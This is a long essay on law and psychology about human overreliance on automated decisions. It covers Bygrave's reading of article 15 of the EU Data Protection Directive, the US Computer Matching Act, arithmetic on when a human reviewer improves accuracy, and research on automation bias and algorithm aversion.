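Lee Bygrave, a research fellow at the Norwegian Research Centre for Computers and Law, examined article 15 closely soon after it took effect. He found that a person could invoke it only if four conditions held together:

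1. There is a decision.
2. It has legal effects on the person, or otherwise affects him significantly.
3. It rests solely on automated data processing.
4. The data processed are intended to evaluate certain personal aspects of him.

Bygrave read "decision" broadly. An organisation could not escape the rule by calling its decision a plan or advice. But the result had to bind the organisation to some degree, so that it was likely to act on it. He considered a website that changes its advertisements according to a visitor's browsing history, where no human seems to decide anything. He thought this could still be a decision, either because the software's operations are sufficiently like human reasoning or because its programmer is the decision-maker.

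Legal effects are fairly easy to identify, since they change someone's rights or duties, but it is harder to say when a decision "significantly" affects someone. Bygrave doubted that the word covered only financial loss, and suggested that the insult of being judged by a machine might sometimes be enough. He treated the person's own reaction as relevant but not decisive. He concluded that the effect must be significantly adverse. A decision that leaves someone's situation unchanged can meet that standard, as when an employer gives applicants psychometric tests and hires none of them.

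Bygrave took "solely" to mean that nobody actively exercises any real influence on the outcome. Read literally, the word would exclude every decision, because people write the programs. On Bygrave's reading, a decision that formally belongs to an official would still be solely automated if it came from the computer and nobody actively assessed the result before making it official. This reading fits the Commission's remark about strict application, and it stops an organisation from avoiding the rule by having someone approve the computer's decisions without assessing them.

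The condition about personal aspects excludes much of what computers do in a benefits office. Bygrave took it to mean aspects of a person's character, such as his abilities, behaviour or preferences. A blood type or bank balance would not count by itself, but an analysis of someone's payment history would. He was unsure about a fully automated decision on eligibility for a retirement pension based only on income and assets. According to an official Norwegian report of 1997, article 15 did not cover such a decision. Bygrave saw solid grounds for thinking it did, because income and assets together form a rudimentary profile and give some indication of creditworthiness. The housing applicant is in almost the same position, so he might have had no claim under article 15 even if the software had sent his refusal by itself.

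Even where all four conditions held, the exceptions could defeat the claim. An organisation could take a wholly automated decision in the course of entering into a contract if it gave the person what he had asked for. Bygrave called the assumption behind this exception fallacious. He imagined a bank's automated loan service that offers a customer a loan but ignores details of his life that would have entitled him to a bigger loan on better terms. The customer goes away content, and the exception applies because he got his loan. Here the customer himself may be the person who trusts the computer too much, and a right that he must choose to exercise is of little use to him if he sees nothing to complain about.

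The Directive required member states to grant a right but let them go further and prohibit such decisions, as Belgium did. Norway, which was not a member state, granted a right. Under that kind of law, an automated decision stands unless somebody objects. On Bygrave's reading, even a successful objection achieved little, because the organisation had to review critically the criteria behind the decision but did not have to change them or add others. If the person reviewing them deferred to the computer, the applicant would get the same answer.

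Bygrave compared the right to a "house of cards" because it applied only if every condition was met, and he thought the data processing then common would easily fail one. There was little authoritative guidance on what the article meant, so he worked from its wording and drafting papers, and his analysis was partly a prediction of how courts and regulators would read it. He still wanted every country to adopt the underlying principle that fully automated assessments of character should not be the sole basis of decisions with serious consequences for people. He also saw practical value in the companion right to know the logic behind such decisions, because an organisation that must explain its logic to outsiders has to understand it, document it and keep the documents available. The Tricot commission had asked for much the same.

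### The official who looks and then defers

Suppose the housing office's software scores applicants for honesty, which plainly concerns their character, and a low score leads to refusal. If the office let the software send the refusals, article 15 would apply. The office could instead have an official click "confirm" without opening the file. On Bygrave's reading the article would still apply, but the applicant would have trouble proving what happened because the record would show a named official's approval.

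In the remaining arrangement, the official reads the file for ten minutes and finds payslips that support everything the applicant said. She hesitates, decides that the system must have information she lacks, and refuses the application. Her decision probably does not rest "solely" on automated processing, because she actively assessed the result and could have changed the outcome. Yet she gave too much weight to an apparently objective result, which is what the Commission feared in 1992. Concern about such deference was one of the two reasons for the rule, but the rule covers a decision only if the human is absent or passive.

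An organisation could therefore take its decisions outside article 15 by adding a human reviewer, even one who rarely disagreed with the computer. The applicant might then be worse off than under full automation, because he would lose the Directive's protections for automated decisions and the reviewer might not help him.

Drawing the line there is reasonably defensible. Evidence, such as the time an official spent on a file, can sometimes show whether anybody assessed a result. How much weight she gave the score is a fact about her thinking, and a rule against giving it "too much" would require a court to decide how much was right. A competent person can also catch a mistake. Still, the drafters had a broader option. In 2014, the European Parliament proposed that the GDPR's rule cover processing that was "solely or predominantly" automated, but as Djeffal recounts, the final regulation dropped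 "predominantly".

### The American rule for computer matches

The principle behind article 15 was slow to spread beyond the EU. In 2000 the EU and the United States agreed on "safe harbor" terms for sending personal data across the Atlantic. The terms omitted the principle, although a committee of European data-protection authorities had wanted it included. Bygrave also found no specific provision for it in the new Canadian and Australian private-sector laws.

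The United States had meanwhile legislated on a related practice, computer matching, in which an agency compares two sets of records to find people who appear in both or whose entries conflict. It might compare a list of benefit claimants with a payroll to find claimants with undeclared wages. The Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988 regulates such programmes when federal agencies take part. Under the Act, an agency may not stop, reduce or finally deny a person's benefit because of a match until it has independently verified the information. It must also tell the person what it has found and give them an opportunity to contest it.

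When a match concerns money, the Act requires the agency to verify the amount of the asset or income, whether the person actually had access to it for his own use, and when he had it. Access matters because a correct match can still mislead. If a claimant's name is on her elderly mother's bank account so that she can pay the bills, a computer will find an account in the claimant's name, though the savings in it may all be her mother's.

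This rule applies whether or not the decision was solely automated. An agency must verify a match before acting against someone because of it, however many officials have looked at the match and agreed with it. If the Act governed the imaginary housing office, the official who read the payslips but deferred to the flag would have broken it by refusing the applicant without establishing his income from a source other than the match. A similar rule for driving licences would have required the states that used the National Driver Register to ask for the original record before refusing a flagged driver.

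The American approach is much narrower. It does not regulate a bank's credit scoring or a private employer's personality tests, which were the Commission's main examples, and it would be hard to extend to them. An official can check whether a man earned 1,400 euros in March, but she cannot confirm a prediction that he will default on a loan, because the default has not happened. She could check the data behind the score, or make the Commission's "flesh and blood" study, but she would still have to decide how far to believe the prediction. Verification before adverse action also does not address omission errors. If a computer fails to report that someone qualifies for a supplement, there is no match to verify.

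Congress relaxed the requirement in 1990. Since then, an agency's data integrity board, an internal body created by the 1988 Act to oversee matching, has been able to waive independent verification of information from another agency's benefit programme if that information covers only a person's identity and the amount paid to them. The board must first have a high degree of confidence that the information is accurate.

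## Is overreliance a harm in itself, or only a cause of wrong decisions?

When Congress relaxed the verification rule in 1990, it treated checking as a protection against mistakes and let agencies skip it if they had good reason to trust the data. Another view is that officials owe people some attention before acting against them, no matter how reliable the data are.

To separate the two views, suppose that the flag in the housing case is correct. The applicant earns too much, as his payslips confirm, and the official refuses him without opening the file. This is not overreliance, which requires a wrong output. But she still deferred to the computer, meaning that she accepted its output without checking it, and she would have done the same if the flag had been wrong. If her deference did him no harm, overreliance matters only because it lets errors through. The best policy would then be whichever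 one produces the fewest errors, which might mean more deference.

### The case for deferring

Psychologists have long compared human judgement with statistical prediction, most famously Paul Meehl in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Both are ways of combining information about a person. A parole board using the clinical method reads a prisoner's file, discusses him and forms an opinion about whether he will reoffend. A board using the mechanical method enters his age, earlier convictions and other facts into a formula and accepts the result.

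Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, reviewed 136 studies of many kinds of prediction and found that mechanical prediction was almost always at least as accurate as clinical judgement. Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, put its average advantage at about 10 per cent in studies of human health and behaviour, though it did substantially better in only 33 to 47 per cent of them, depending on the analysis. A formula that only equals an expert may still be preferable, because it costs less and always gives the same answer for the same information.

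Experiments with automated aids provide some further support: Skitka's students, for example, did better overall with an imperfect aid than without one.

This evidence supports a serious objection to treating overreliance as a harm in itself, which is that an official who overrides the computer may often replace a better judgement with a worse one. Weizenbaum faced the same objection. Even Celeste and De Gregorio, who defend the European rule, ask in *Digital Humanism* why the GDPR should limit automated decisions if these appear more accurate and quicker than human judgement.

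The studies do not show that a human reviewer is useless, however. They compare experts with formulas, whereas an official who sees the software's flags can follow most of them and overrule a few. She may also have information that the software lacks. Meehl allowed for this. If a formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, and someone learns that he has just broken his leg, it is sensible to ignore the formula. Payslips that contradict a tax record give an official a similar reason to overrule the software. But an official who treats every sympathetic letter as such a reason risks doing worse than the software.

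The case for deference also depends on whether the answer can be checked. It is much stronger for risk scores, since nobody can look up whether a man will reoffend, than for the flag in the housing office, where a payslip may settle whether he earned more than the limit in March.

### When a reviewer adds errors

For yes-or-no decisions, simple arithmetic shows when a reviewer improves on the software. As Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, explain, the final decision is right if she accepts a right output or overrides a wrong one. Let p be the share of outputs that are right, a the share of right outputs that she accepts, and c the share of wrong outputs that she catches. Then:

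accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·c

Suppose that the software handles 1,000 applications and gets 900 of them right, so that p = 0.9. Four reviewers would produce these results:

| Reviewer | a | c | Software's errors that remain | New errors by the reviewer | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 1 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Careful | 0.95 | 0.6 | 40 | 45 | 85 |
| Sceptical | 0.9 | 0.6 | 40 | 90 | 130 |
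| Rejects one output in ten at random | 0.9 | 0.1 | 90 | 90 | 180 |

The careful reviewer makes fewer errors than the software alone, though she introduced more than half of those that remain. The sceptical reviewer catches as many of the software's errors but rejects correct outputs twice as often, so her office makes 30 more errors than if it had always followed the software. Schoeffer and colleagues report that people in experiments often cannot tell correct recommendations from wrong ones, which makes the random reviewer less far-fetched than she sounds.

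Small changes in a matter so much because right outputs outnumber wrong ones by nine to one. A reviewer reduces the number of errors only if she corrects more than she introduces:

(1 − p)·c > p·(1 − a)

If the software is right 90 per cent of the time, a reviewer improves accuracy only if she rejects wrong outputs at more than nine times the rate at which she rejects right ones. If she catches 60 per cent of the wrong outputs, she has to reject fewer than about 6.7 per cent of the right ones. If the software improves until it is right 99 per cent of the time and she still catches 60 per cent of its errors, that limit falls to about 0.6 per cent. So if accuracy is all that counts, a reviewer becomes harder to justify as the software improves.

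Schoeffer and colleagues derive a related limit. If a system is 90 per cent accurate, anyone who accepts fewer than 80 per cent of its outputs is certain to do worse than the system alone. Out of 1,000 outputs, that person would reject more than 200, of which at most 100 could be wrong, and so would reject more correct outputs than wrong ones.

The formula applies only where there are two possible answers, because rejecting the wrong one then leaves the right one. An official who rejects a wrong estimate of someone's income may replace it with another wrong one.

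So the objection is right that an office that cared only about its total number of errors should prefer blind acceptance to the sceptical reviewer. But the total reveals little about how people reached their decisions. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that accuracy can rise just because staff accept more recommendations. The sceptical reviewer, for example, would cut her errors from 130 to 100 by accepting every recommendation without reading the files. Raees and Papangelis call such behaviour compliance, and deny that it is appropriate reliance even when it improves performance.

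Counting how often staff accept the output does not solve this problem, because agreement alone is not evidence of reliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also makes this point. The careful reviewer accepts 855 right outputs, and her figures would be the same whether she read all of those files and agreed or opened only the files that looked odd.

### Who gets the wrong decision

The total also gives every error equal weight. Suppose the software recommends refusing 300 of the 1,000 applicants, and its 100 errors are all refusals of people who qualify. The sceptical reviewer corrects 60 of these. If her 90 new errors are all payments to people the software had rightly refused, total errors rise from 100 to 130, but wrong refusals fall from 100 to 40. A housing office could reasonably prefer that result.

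The opposite can happen with the careful reviewer. If the software's 100 errors are all payments to people who do not qualify, and her 45 new errors are all refusals of people who do, total errors fall from 100 to 85, but 45 people lose help with their rent that the software would have given them. The burden can also fall unevenly on different groups. *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2022) mentions evidence that a system that only advises people can lead to more unequal results than either the people or the system alone.

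Creel and Hellman are mainly concerned with errors that repeatedly affect the same person. They argue that a single arbitrary decision by an employer or a lender does not usually wrong anyone. A manager who interviews only candidates with purple shoelaces is foolish, but in their view candidates have no general right to a sensible manager. But when a whole sector uses the same software, or different software built on the same data, a person whom the software misjudges may be rejected throughout that sector. They report that more than a third of the Fortune 100, a list of the largest American companies, used the same screening tool for job candidates. Ordinary fairness tests could miss the problem, because error rates can be equal across groups while the software keeps misjudging the same individuals.

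When several lenders use the same score, overreliance makes it more likely that one error will shut a person out completely. Suppose three lenders use a score that is wrongly low for one borrower. If nobody checks it, all three refuse her. If a reviewer at each lender catches 60 per cent of wrong scores, and the reviewers succeed or fail independently, the chance that all three miss the error is 0.4³, or about 6 per cent. The real chance would probably be higher, since an error that is hard for one reviewer to see is likely to be hard for the others, but even imperfect checking can stop all three lenders from refusing her.

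Creel and Hellman think that exclusion on this scale needs justification even when the software is not arbitrary, although the lender then has at least some reason for it. But that concern is mainly about uniformity. If the borrower really is a bad risk, three attentive reviewers might all agree with the score and exclude her just as completely.

Their tolerance of isolated errors does not apply to the benefits office either, because they are discussing fields such as hiring and lending, where no specific criteria bind the decision-maker. The law sets out who qualifies for housing support, so a single wrong refusal deprives an applicant of something he is entitled to.

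### Having to disprove the computer

If officials accept a software flag unless somebody refutes it, the applicant has to do the checking. He must find out what data the software used, gather his documents and persuade someone to look at them. Bygrave, in *Machine Learning, Cognitive Sovereignty and Data Protection Rights*, describes welfare systems in which people accused of cheating must go to great lengths to prove their innocence, even when there is solid evidence of error. He cites Australia's automated debt-recovery scheme, robodebt, as an example, and adds that the people affected are usually among the least able to stand up for their rights.

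An office's accuracy figures can hide this harm. If an applicant wins his appeal, the office may count his case as correctly decided, even though he went six months without help with his rent. Another applicant who is equally entitled may never appeal because he assumes the computer is right. People whom the office pays by mistake have no reason to appeal. The errors that reach an appeal body are therefore a poor sample of all the office's errors.

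This harm depends largely on the output being wrong, since a man who does not qualify loses nothing he was entitled to. But he may still want to know why the office refused him. Creel and Hellman list three uses for an explanation: it can discourage decisions based on race or other improper grounds, help people correct false data, and show them what to change. A borrower whom a bank rightly refuses can still use the last of these, for example by paying off a debt before she applies again.

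Bringas Colmenarejo (2025), in *A Legal and Technical Assessment of the Rights to Information*, makes a similar point using the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh's term "informed self-advocacy". This is the ability to represent one's interests and values to the people who decide, which requires some knowledge of their rules. An official who has merely deferred to a system is in a weak position to help, because she may know no more about the reasons than the applicant does. But a fully automated system that gave clear and truthful reasons might serve the applicant better than this official could. The lack of an explanation is what harms the correctly refused applicant, and deference is only one possible cause of that lack.

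Human decisions can be obscure too. Bygrave mentions the arcane credit scoring of the United States before the 1970s and cronyism in the allocation of French public childcare places. Bringas Colmenarejo adds that human brains are also black boxes, and that people generally have no right to an explanation when a private organisation's staff make a decision about them. This is a fair objection to holding machines to a special standard, but it does not justify withholding reasons, since an explanation is just as useful to a rejected applicant whether a person or a machine made the decision.

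### A decision that nobody made

If a judge signs her clerk's draft judgment without reading it, the parties have a complaint even if the verdict is right, because the law gave the decision to her and she did not make it. An official who confirms an automated flag without reading it does much the same thing in a smaller matter. The European Commission warned of this abdication in 1992. Bygrave identifies the same concern behind each generation of European rules on automated decisions, namely that people should take part in important decisions about other people and keep responsibility for them.

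The concern about overreliance does not depend on people being more accurate than machines. Celeste and De Gregorio recount that French senators conceded in 1977 that judges are fallible, but still wanted judgments to be "essentially human" so that a person would have to answer for judging another.

When a refusal is wrong, deference to the software also makes it hard to find anyone who will answer for the mistake. The official can blame the software. Its supplier can reply that the software only made a recommendation and that the official decided. Her manager can point to a procedure that required her to review every file. All three may be telling the truth, and the applicant still doesn't know whom to hold responsible.

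This argument assumes, however, that the law requires a person to judge. Nobody expects an official to reflect on each civil servant's monthly pay. A parliament could let software decide some benefit claims and make the head of the agency answer publicly for the software's errors. That might be more honest than employing reviewers who approve decisions without examining them. But an institution that promises a person will consider a case breaks that promise if nobody does, even if the result is correct. Of the arguments that do not depend on error, this one rests on the fewest speculative assumptions, since it needs no theory of what machines can understand.

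### Attention and dignity

Celeste and De Gregorio base their defence of the European rule mainly on human dignity. They imagine that the most powerful machine may one day understand human nature "at 99.9%", and argue that the GDPR protects the remaining 0.1%. In their view, no machine can fully understand a person, and reducing someone's life to data treats them as an object. They accept that this protection has an economic cost.

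Part of this is an argument about error. If the missing 0.1 per cent is relevant to the decision, the machine will sometimes decide wrongly, and the accuracy formula already includes those errors. If the missing part is irrelevant, it is unclear what the applicant gains from having somebody consider it. For example, comparing his income with a limit requires no insight into his character.

When a refusal is correct, the argument that overreliance is a harm in itself has to rest on the lack of human attention. Many people would feel insulted if an office denied them help with their rent and nobody thought them worth ten minutes. Others would rather have a machine process the details of their debts or illnesses than have a stranger read them, and a human reviewer can be contemptuous. The harm is real for some people, but it varies too much from person to person to support a rule that a human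 must examine every file.

The GDPR allows wholly automated decisions in some circumstances, for example when a person consents. Celeste and De Gregorio ask how respect for dignity can have exceptions. They answer that the regulation still lets the person demand human intervention, give his point of view and contest the decision. They call this a "re-humanisation" of the decision. This answer works only if the human who intervenes is willing to disagree with the computer's decision. If she defers to it, the person gets the same decision again without the human attention he asked for.

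Their answer also suggests that an office could respect dignity with fewer errors by giving a hearing to everyone who asks for one, instead of reviewing every file. In the sceptical reviewer's office, reviewing every file leads to 30 more wrong decisions per 1,000, and some of these may affect people who never wanted a human to look at their case.

### Whose standard of correctness?

In the housing case the law sets the income limit, and the software only applies it. Many systems instead measure something their builders had to define. Suppose a letting agency buys a score for "reliable" tenants, and the supplier counts any tenant who takes a landlord to court as unreliable. Even if the score predicts such lawsuits extremely well, an agent who follows it has adopted a rule about who deserves a home, one she did not choose and may not know about. The p in the accuracy formula also depends on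 the supplier's definition, so an excellent figure would not reveal the problem.

Bringas Colmenarejo explains why this power tends to concentrate. Many organisations cannot build their own systems, and even some that are able to do so buy from the same suppliers as everyone else. One system then replaces or influences the criteria of many people. A human official can help or harm only the people whose cases she handles, while a supplier's choices affect every case its software handles. Bringas Colmenarejo's examples include SCHUFA, a German credit bureau that receives data from about 10,000 partners and provides a credit score for all German residents. Few people can avoid such a system without giving up things they need.

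The Tricot commission had similar fears about the experts who built planning models. The argument applies to correct outputs as much as to wrong ones, but overreliance only partly explains the supplier's power. An official who checks every payslip still applies the supplier's criteria unless she has authority to question them, and her office may have given up that authority in the contract. Her deference adds to the supplier's power because she meets the applicants and is well placed to notice when a criterion produces absurd results.

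Taking power away from individual officials can also be an improvement. Bringas Colmenarejo cites the view that bureaucracies adopted formal rules partly to control the subjectivity and inconsistency of their staff, and added procedures for using relevant information, hearing challenges and correcting mistakes. If a parliament sets the criteria openly and people can contest the results, uniform software may give applicants more influence than they had over the private opinions of individual officials. Applicants lose that influence when a supplier sets the criteria in secret and staff never question the output, even if every decision is correct by the supplier's standard.

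## Why do attentive people defer to machines?

Staff can stop questioning software without being lazy or gullible. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulator study in which pilots received a false computer message that an engine was on fire. Nearly all of them shut the engine down, although the experimenters had reminded them beforehand that the cockpit had five other indicators of an engine fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to keep the engine running.

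These pilots knew the right rule but did not follow it. Since the 1990s, researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have explained such lapses largely by where people direct their attention. The effort of checking, shared responsibility and fear of blame can also make even a sceptical person defer.

### The cockpit experiment of 1999

Skitka published her experiment on eighty students in 1999 with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Aviation Today described it as the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer aid. Each student flew eight flights of just over eight minutes. Her main job was to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, which took constant attention. She also had to press a button whenever her aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. A neglected gauge returned to normal after ten seconds,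 so a student who looked away too long might never learn that she had missed it.

Students who had the aid mostly read its messages instead of keeping watch themselves, which helps to explain why they missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3 per cent. Those with the aid also followed its wrong instructions 65 per cent of the time, but there is no comparison group for this figure because the other students received no instructions.

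The students with the aid rated the task as difficult as those without it did, and reported working just as hard. Although they watched the gauges less closely, their tracking of the target was not measurably better.

Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more mistakes. Their agreement had a correlation of 0.44 with missing events and 0.66 with following wrong instructions. This fits Skitka's view that people treat a computer somewhat like a colleague and tend to work less hard in a group than alone, which psychologists call social loafing. But the students answered after the flights, so some may have been excusing a poor performance.

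A second experiment tested whether a human colleague would help. Of 144 students, 48 flew alone and the rest flew in pairs. In each pair, the co-pilot helped watch the instruments while doing multiplication problems. The pairs made no fewer errors of either kind. Having a busy supervisor countersign each refusal at a benefits office might similarly fail to reduce errors.

Self-doubt may also contribute. Aviation Today suggested that a pilot who has not been following events closely may assume that he has missed something rather than that the computer is wrong. The housing official is in much the same position when she finds payslips that contradict a flag and supposes that the system must have information she lacks.

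Asking people afterwards what they checked will not reliably reveal any of this. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that pilots of highly automated aircraft, tested in a simulator, were likely to "remember" confirming signs that had never appeared. An official could therefore sincerely say that the file supported the flag when it did not.

### Misuse, disuse and abuse

In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley placed such errors in a wider scheme of four categories. Use is a person's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is over-relying on automation, and disuse is neglecting it. Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how it will affect the people who work with it.

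"Humans and Automation: Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse" (1997) attributes disuse, the neglect of automation, largely to false alarms, which are hard to avoid when the target is rare. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 applications are fraudulent, and that software flags 90 per cent of the fraudulent ones and 5 per cent of the honest ones. It will flag 18 fraudulent applications and 49 honest ones, so nearly three quarters of its flags will be wrong. Officials who learn this may begin to dismiss flags without reading the files, and some of the 18 frauds will get through. The designers could raise the threshold for a flag, but the software would then miss more frauds, and officials who assumed that unflagged applications were honest would make more omission errors.

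Abuse of automation means letting the official's role become a by-product of the software, as when a manager buys software to decide most of each case and gives staff whatever work is left. An official might then have to watch for rare errors all day, with too little time to open the files. Parasuraman and Riley held that such abuse can promote both misuse and disuse. If so, people who never see an application are partly responsible for an official's overreliance.

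### How attention moves away from a reliable system

Parasuraman and Manzey's model of 2010 explains how a careful person can become complacent. In the housing office, the process would run roughly as follows:

1. The official opens every flagged file in her first month. The payslips nearly always agree with the flag, and she comes to trust the software.
2. The telephone rings and people arrive in the waiting room. These tasks need her immediately, while the flags seem to be taking care of themselves, so she gives the other tasks more of her attention.
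3. She opens fewer files, or opens them and reads less closely.
4. The software wrongly flags a man who qualifies. She refuses him, and nothing on her screen suggests that anything went wrong.

Each time someone skips checking a computer's output and nothing goes wrong, they have a little more reason to think the check was unnecessary. Parasuraman and Manzey call this "learned carelessness". If they notice a failure, their trust falls and they check more. A pilot usually discovers that an instrument has failed, but an official may never hear from an applicant they wrongly refused.

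In this model, a person can be inattentive even while looking straight at the right instrument. She may not take in what it shows because her mind is on something else or because she expects it to agree with the computer. An office could record that an official opened the payslips and still not know whether she had compared them with the flag. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that both experts and beginners are susceptible, and that practice alone does not solve the problem.

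The earlier paper *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) supports the emphasis on competing tasks. Participants supervised an automated engine monitor while doing two other flight tasks by hand. They caught far fewer of the monitor's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. When watching the monitor was their only task, they caught nearly all the failures.

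Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and Complacency*, argued that missing a failure does not prove that someone was complacent. A person with several things to watch can only sample each of them, and even a perfect sampling schedule will miss some brief failures. To establish complacency, a researcher has to show that the person checked less often than the system's error rate and the seriousness of its errors warranted. This affects who is to blame for a missed error. An official who has to decide 40 files before lunch may be dividing her attention as well as anyone could, in which case the fault lies with whoever set her workload.

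### Why better software can make errors harder to catch

Improving the software makes checking less rewarding. If one flag in ten is wrong and each check takes ten minutes, an official who opens every file finds a mistake about every hour and forty minutes. If one flag in a hundred is wrong, she finds one after nearly 17 hours of checking. At that error rate, an official who opens only one flagged file in fifty would find one mistake per 5,000 flags. She would see very few of the software's mistakes and have little idea what they look like.

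The remaining mistakes are probably also harder to notice, because developers can most easily remove errors that produce absurd results, such as a negative income. An out-of-date salary that looks ordinary is more likely to go uncorrected.

Whether applicants end up worse off depends on how quickly vigilance falls. With p again the share of flags that are right, and c the share of wrong ones that the official catches, the share of all flags that are wrong and uncaught is:

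(1 − p)·(1 − c)

Suppose software flags 1,000 people for refusal, 90% of the flags are correct, and the official reviewing them catches 60% of the wrong ones. Forty wrong flags get through. If an upgrade raises accuracy to 95% but the official relaxes and catches only 10% of the wrong flags, 45 get through, so the office wrongly refuses more people with better software. If the upgrade raises accuracy to 99%, however, at most ten get through, even if she stops checking altogether. Very reliable software can therefore be safer overall even when almost none of its remaining errors are caught. *Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) reports that bank leaders are beginning to worry about staff who miss the mistakes of AI models that are right most of the time.

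### Queues, accountability and blame

Inattention only partly explains why people defer to machines. Laux and Ruschemeier attribute automation bias to interacting technical, psychological, social and organisational causes. Some of these would affect even an official who was concentrating fully.

Checking a machine's output takes time, which keeps other people waiting. An official who confirms a flag in two minutes can decide 30 cases an hour, but one who spends ten minutes on each file can decide only six. *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026) includes this effect in a mathematical model of online medicine, in which how far clinicians rely on an algorithm affects how fast they work and so how long patients wait. Managers who watch the queue therefore have a reason to welcome more reliance, whatever the office's written procedure requires. Applicants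 who urgently need a decision may welcome it too.

Mosier and colleagues tested whether their pilots would check more carefully if they had to answer for the result, but the accountability they imposed had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they dealt with the automation were, however, more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors. The researchers noticed this pattern only after the experiment, and conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check more. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, found that students made fewer errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. What people have to answer for probably matters, since an official who must account for the length of her queue has a reason to check less.

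She may also expect more blame for wrongly overriding the software than for wrongly following it. If she follows a wrong flag, she can point to the system, but if she overrides a correct one, the mistake is hers alone. Let q be the probability, given everything she has read, that the flag is wrong. Let F be the penalty she expects for following a wrong flag, and O the penalty for overriding a right one. If she cares only about penalties, she will override the flag when:

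q·F > (1 − q)·O, or equivalently q > O / (O + F)

If an official faces equal penalties for wrongly overriding the software's flag and wrongly accepting it, she overrides any flag she thinks is more likely wrong than right. If the penalty for wrongly overriding is four times as large, she has to be more than 80 per cent sure that the flag is wrong. An official who has read the payslips carefully and puts the chance of a wrong flag at 70 per cent would still refuse the applicant housing support, even though she does not trust the software.

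There is little evidence for this asymmetry, and the closest experiments suggest the opposite. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) cite research in which people preferred doctors who made medical decisions without consulting an algorithm. But that research concerned how the public judges a professional for seeking a computer's advice, while the official worries about how her manager will judge her for rejecting it. A doctor could plausibly lose patients' respect for using a diagnostic system and still get into trouble with the hospital for overruling it.

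### People who reject a better forecaster

Other research found people relying on computers too little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey's *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) reports five studies with 2,367 participants in all. In three of them, participants played an admissions officer and predicted how well real business students had performed. They could stake their bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or on a human's, either their own or another participant's. Before choosing, some participants saw the results of 15 forecasts by the model, the human or both, while others saw none.

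Human forecasts had more error than the model's in every study, by 15 to 29 per cent for the students' performance and by at least 90 per cent in the two studies about airline passengers in American states. Yet in all four studies that made the comparison, people who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. This was true even of those who had also seen the human's results, although 83 per cent of them had just seen the model outperform the human.

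Confidence ratings may explain why. In the first study, seeing the model's results lowered participants' average confidence in it from about 3.0 to 2.5 on a five-point scale. Participants who saw only their own results did not become significantly less confident in themselves, although their errors were larger than the model's. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person who makes the same mistake, and called the resulting reluctance to use algorithms "algorithm aversion".

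Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, received advice that he weighed 163 pounds, and guessed again. Everyone got the same number, but half of them read that it came from an algorithm and half that it came from other people. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards it:

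weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

On average, participants moved 45% of the way from their first guess toward the advice when it came from an algorithm, and 30% when it came from other people. At those rates, someone who first guessed 143 pounds would move to 152 on an algorithm's advice and to 149 on other people's. Participants also relied more on the algorithm when they predicted the popularity of songs, and even when they predicted whether one stranger would find another attractive. When Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the results of the attraction experiment, they expected, on average, that participants would rely less on the algorithm than on people.

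People can show algorithm appreciation without relying too much on algorithms. The man in the photograph weighed 164 pounds, so people who moved further towards the advice became more accurate. In another experiment, the algorithm combined 314 people's estimates, so participants should have adopted its answer almost entirely. They gave it an average weight of only 0.34, compared with 0.24 for a single person's advice. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) points out that unreflective appreciation can turn into overreliance, and cites research in which consumers made worse purchases because they relied too much on algorithmic recommendations.

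### Reconciling the findings

The two sets of findings conflict less than their names suggest. Logg and colleagues measured reliance before people had seen the algorithm make mistakes. Participants in Dietvorst's studies who had seen no results also chose the model at least as often as the human. Aversion appeared mainly after people had seen the model make mistakes.

People also defer to an algorithm more readily when the alternative is another person's judgement than when it is their own. When Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task without showing any past results, 88 per cent of participants preferred the algorithm to another person, but only 66 per cent preferred it to themselves. Some apparent aversion to algorithms is therefore people's overconfidence in their own judgement. The researchers also tested 70 national-security professionals, who gave little weight to advice from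 any source. With an algorithm's advice available, their forecasts were less accurate than those of lay people.

People's preference between a human and a machine can also depend on what they know about how well each performs. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) reanalysed data from an influential set of experiments and found that patients preferred a human doctor to an AI system only when the two had performed equally well in the past. Patients clearly preferred the AI when they knew it was better. The original experiments had suggested that patients always prefer the doctor. *In Praise of Computation* (2025) found people about equally divided between a human and an algorithm across a range of settings. Many moved towards the algorithm when they learned something about it, though many others did not. People seem to have no general attitude towards algorithms that would predict how a particular official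 will behave.

These findings are consistent with the cockpit experiments because the tasks were different. Dietvorst's participants made one deliberate choice after seeing how far off each of the model's forecasts had been. Rejecting the model meant no extra work, since they had to make their own forecasts anyway. Skitka's students had to decide repeatedly whether to look at a gauge while their hands were busy, and they could discover the aid's mistakes only by looking. A person may therefore dislike a system when asked to choose it and still stop checking it once it is in place.

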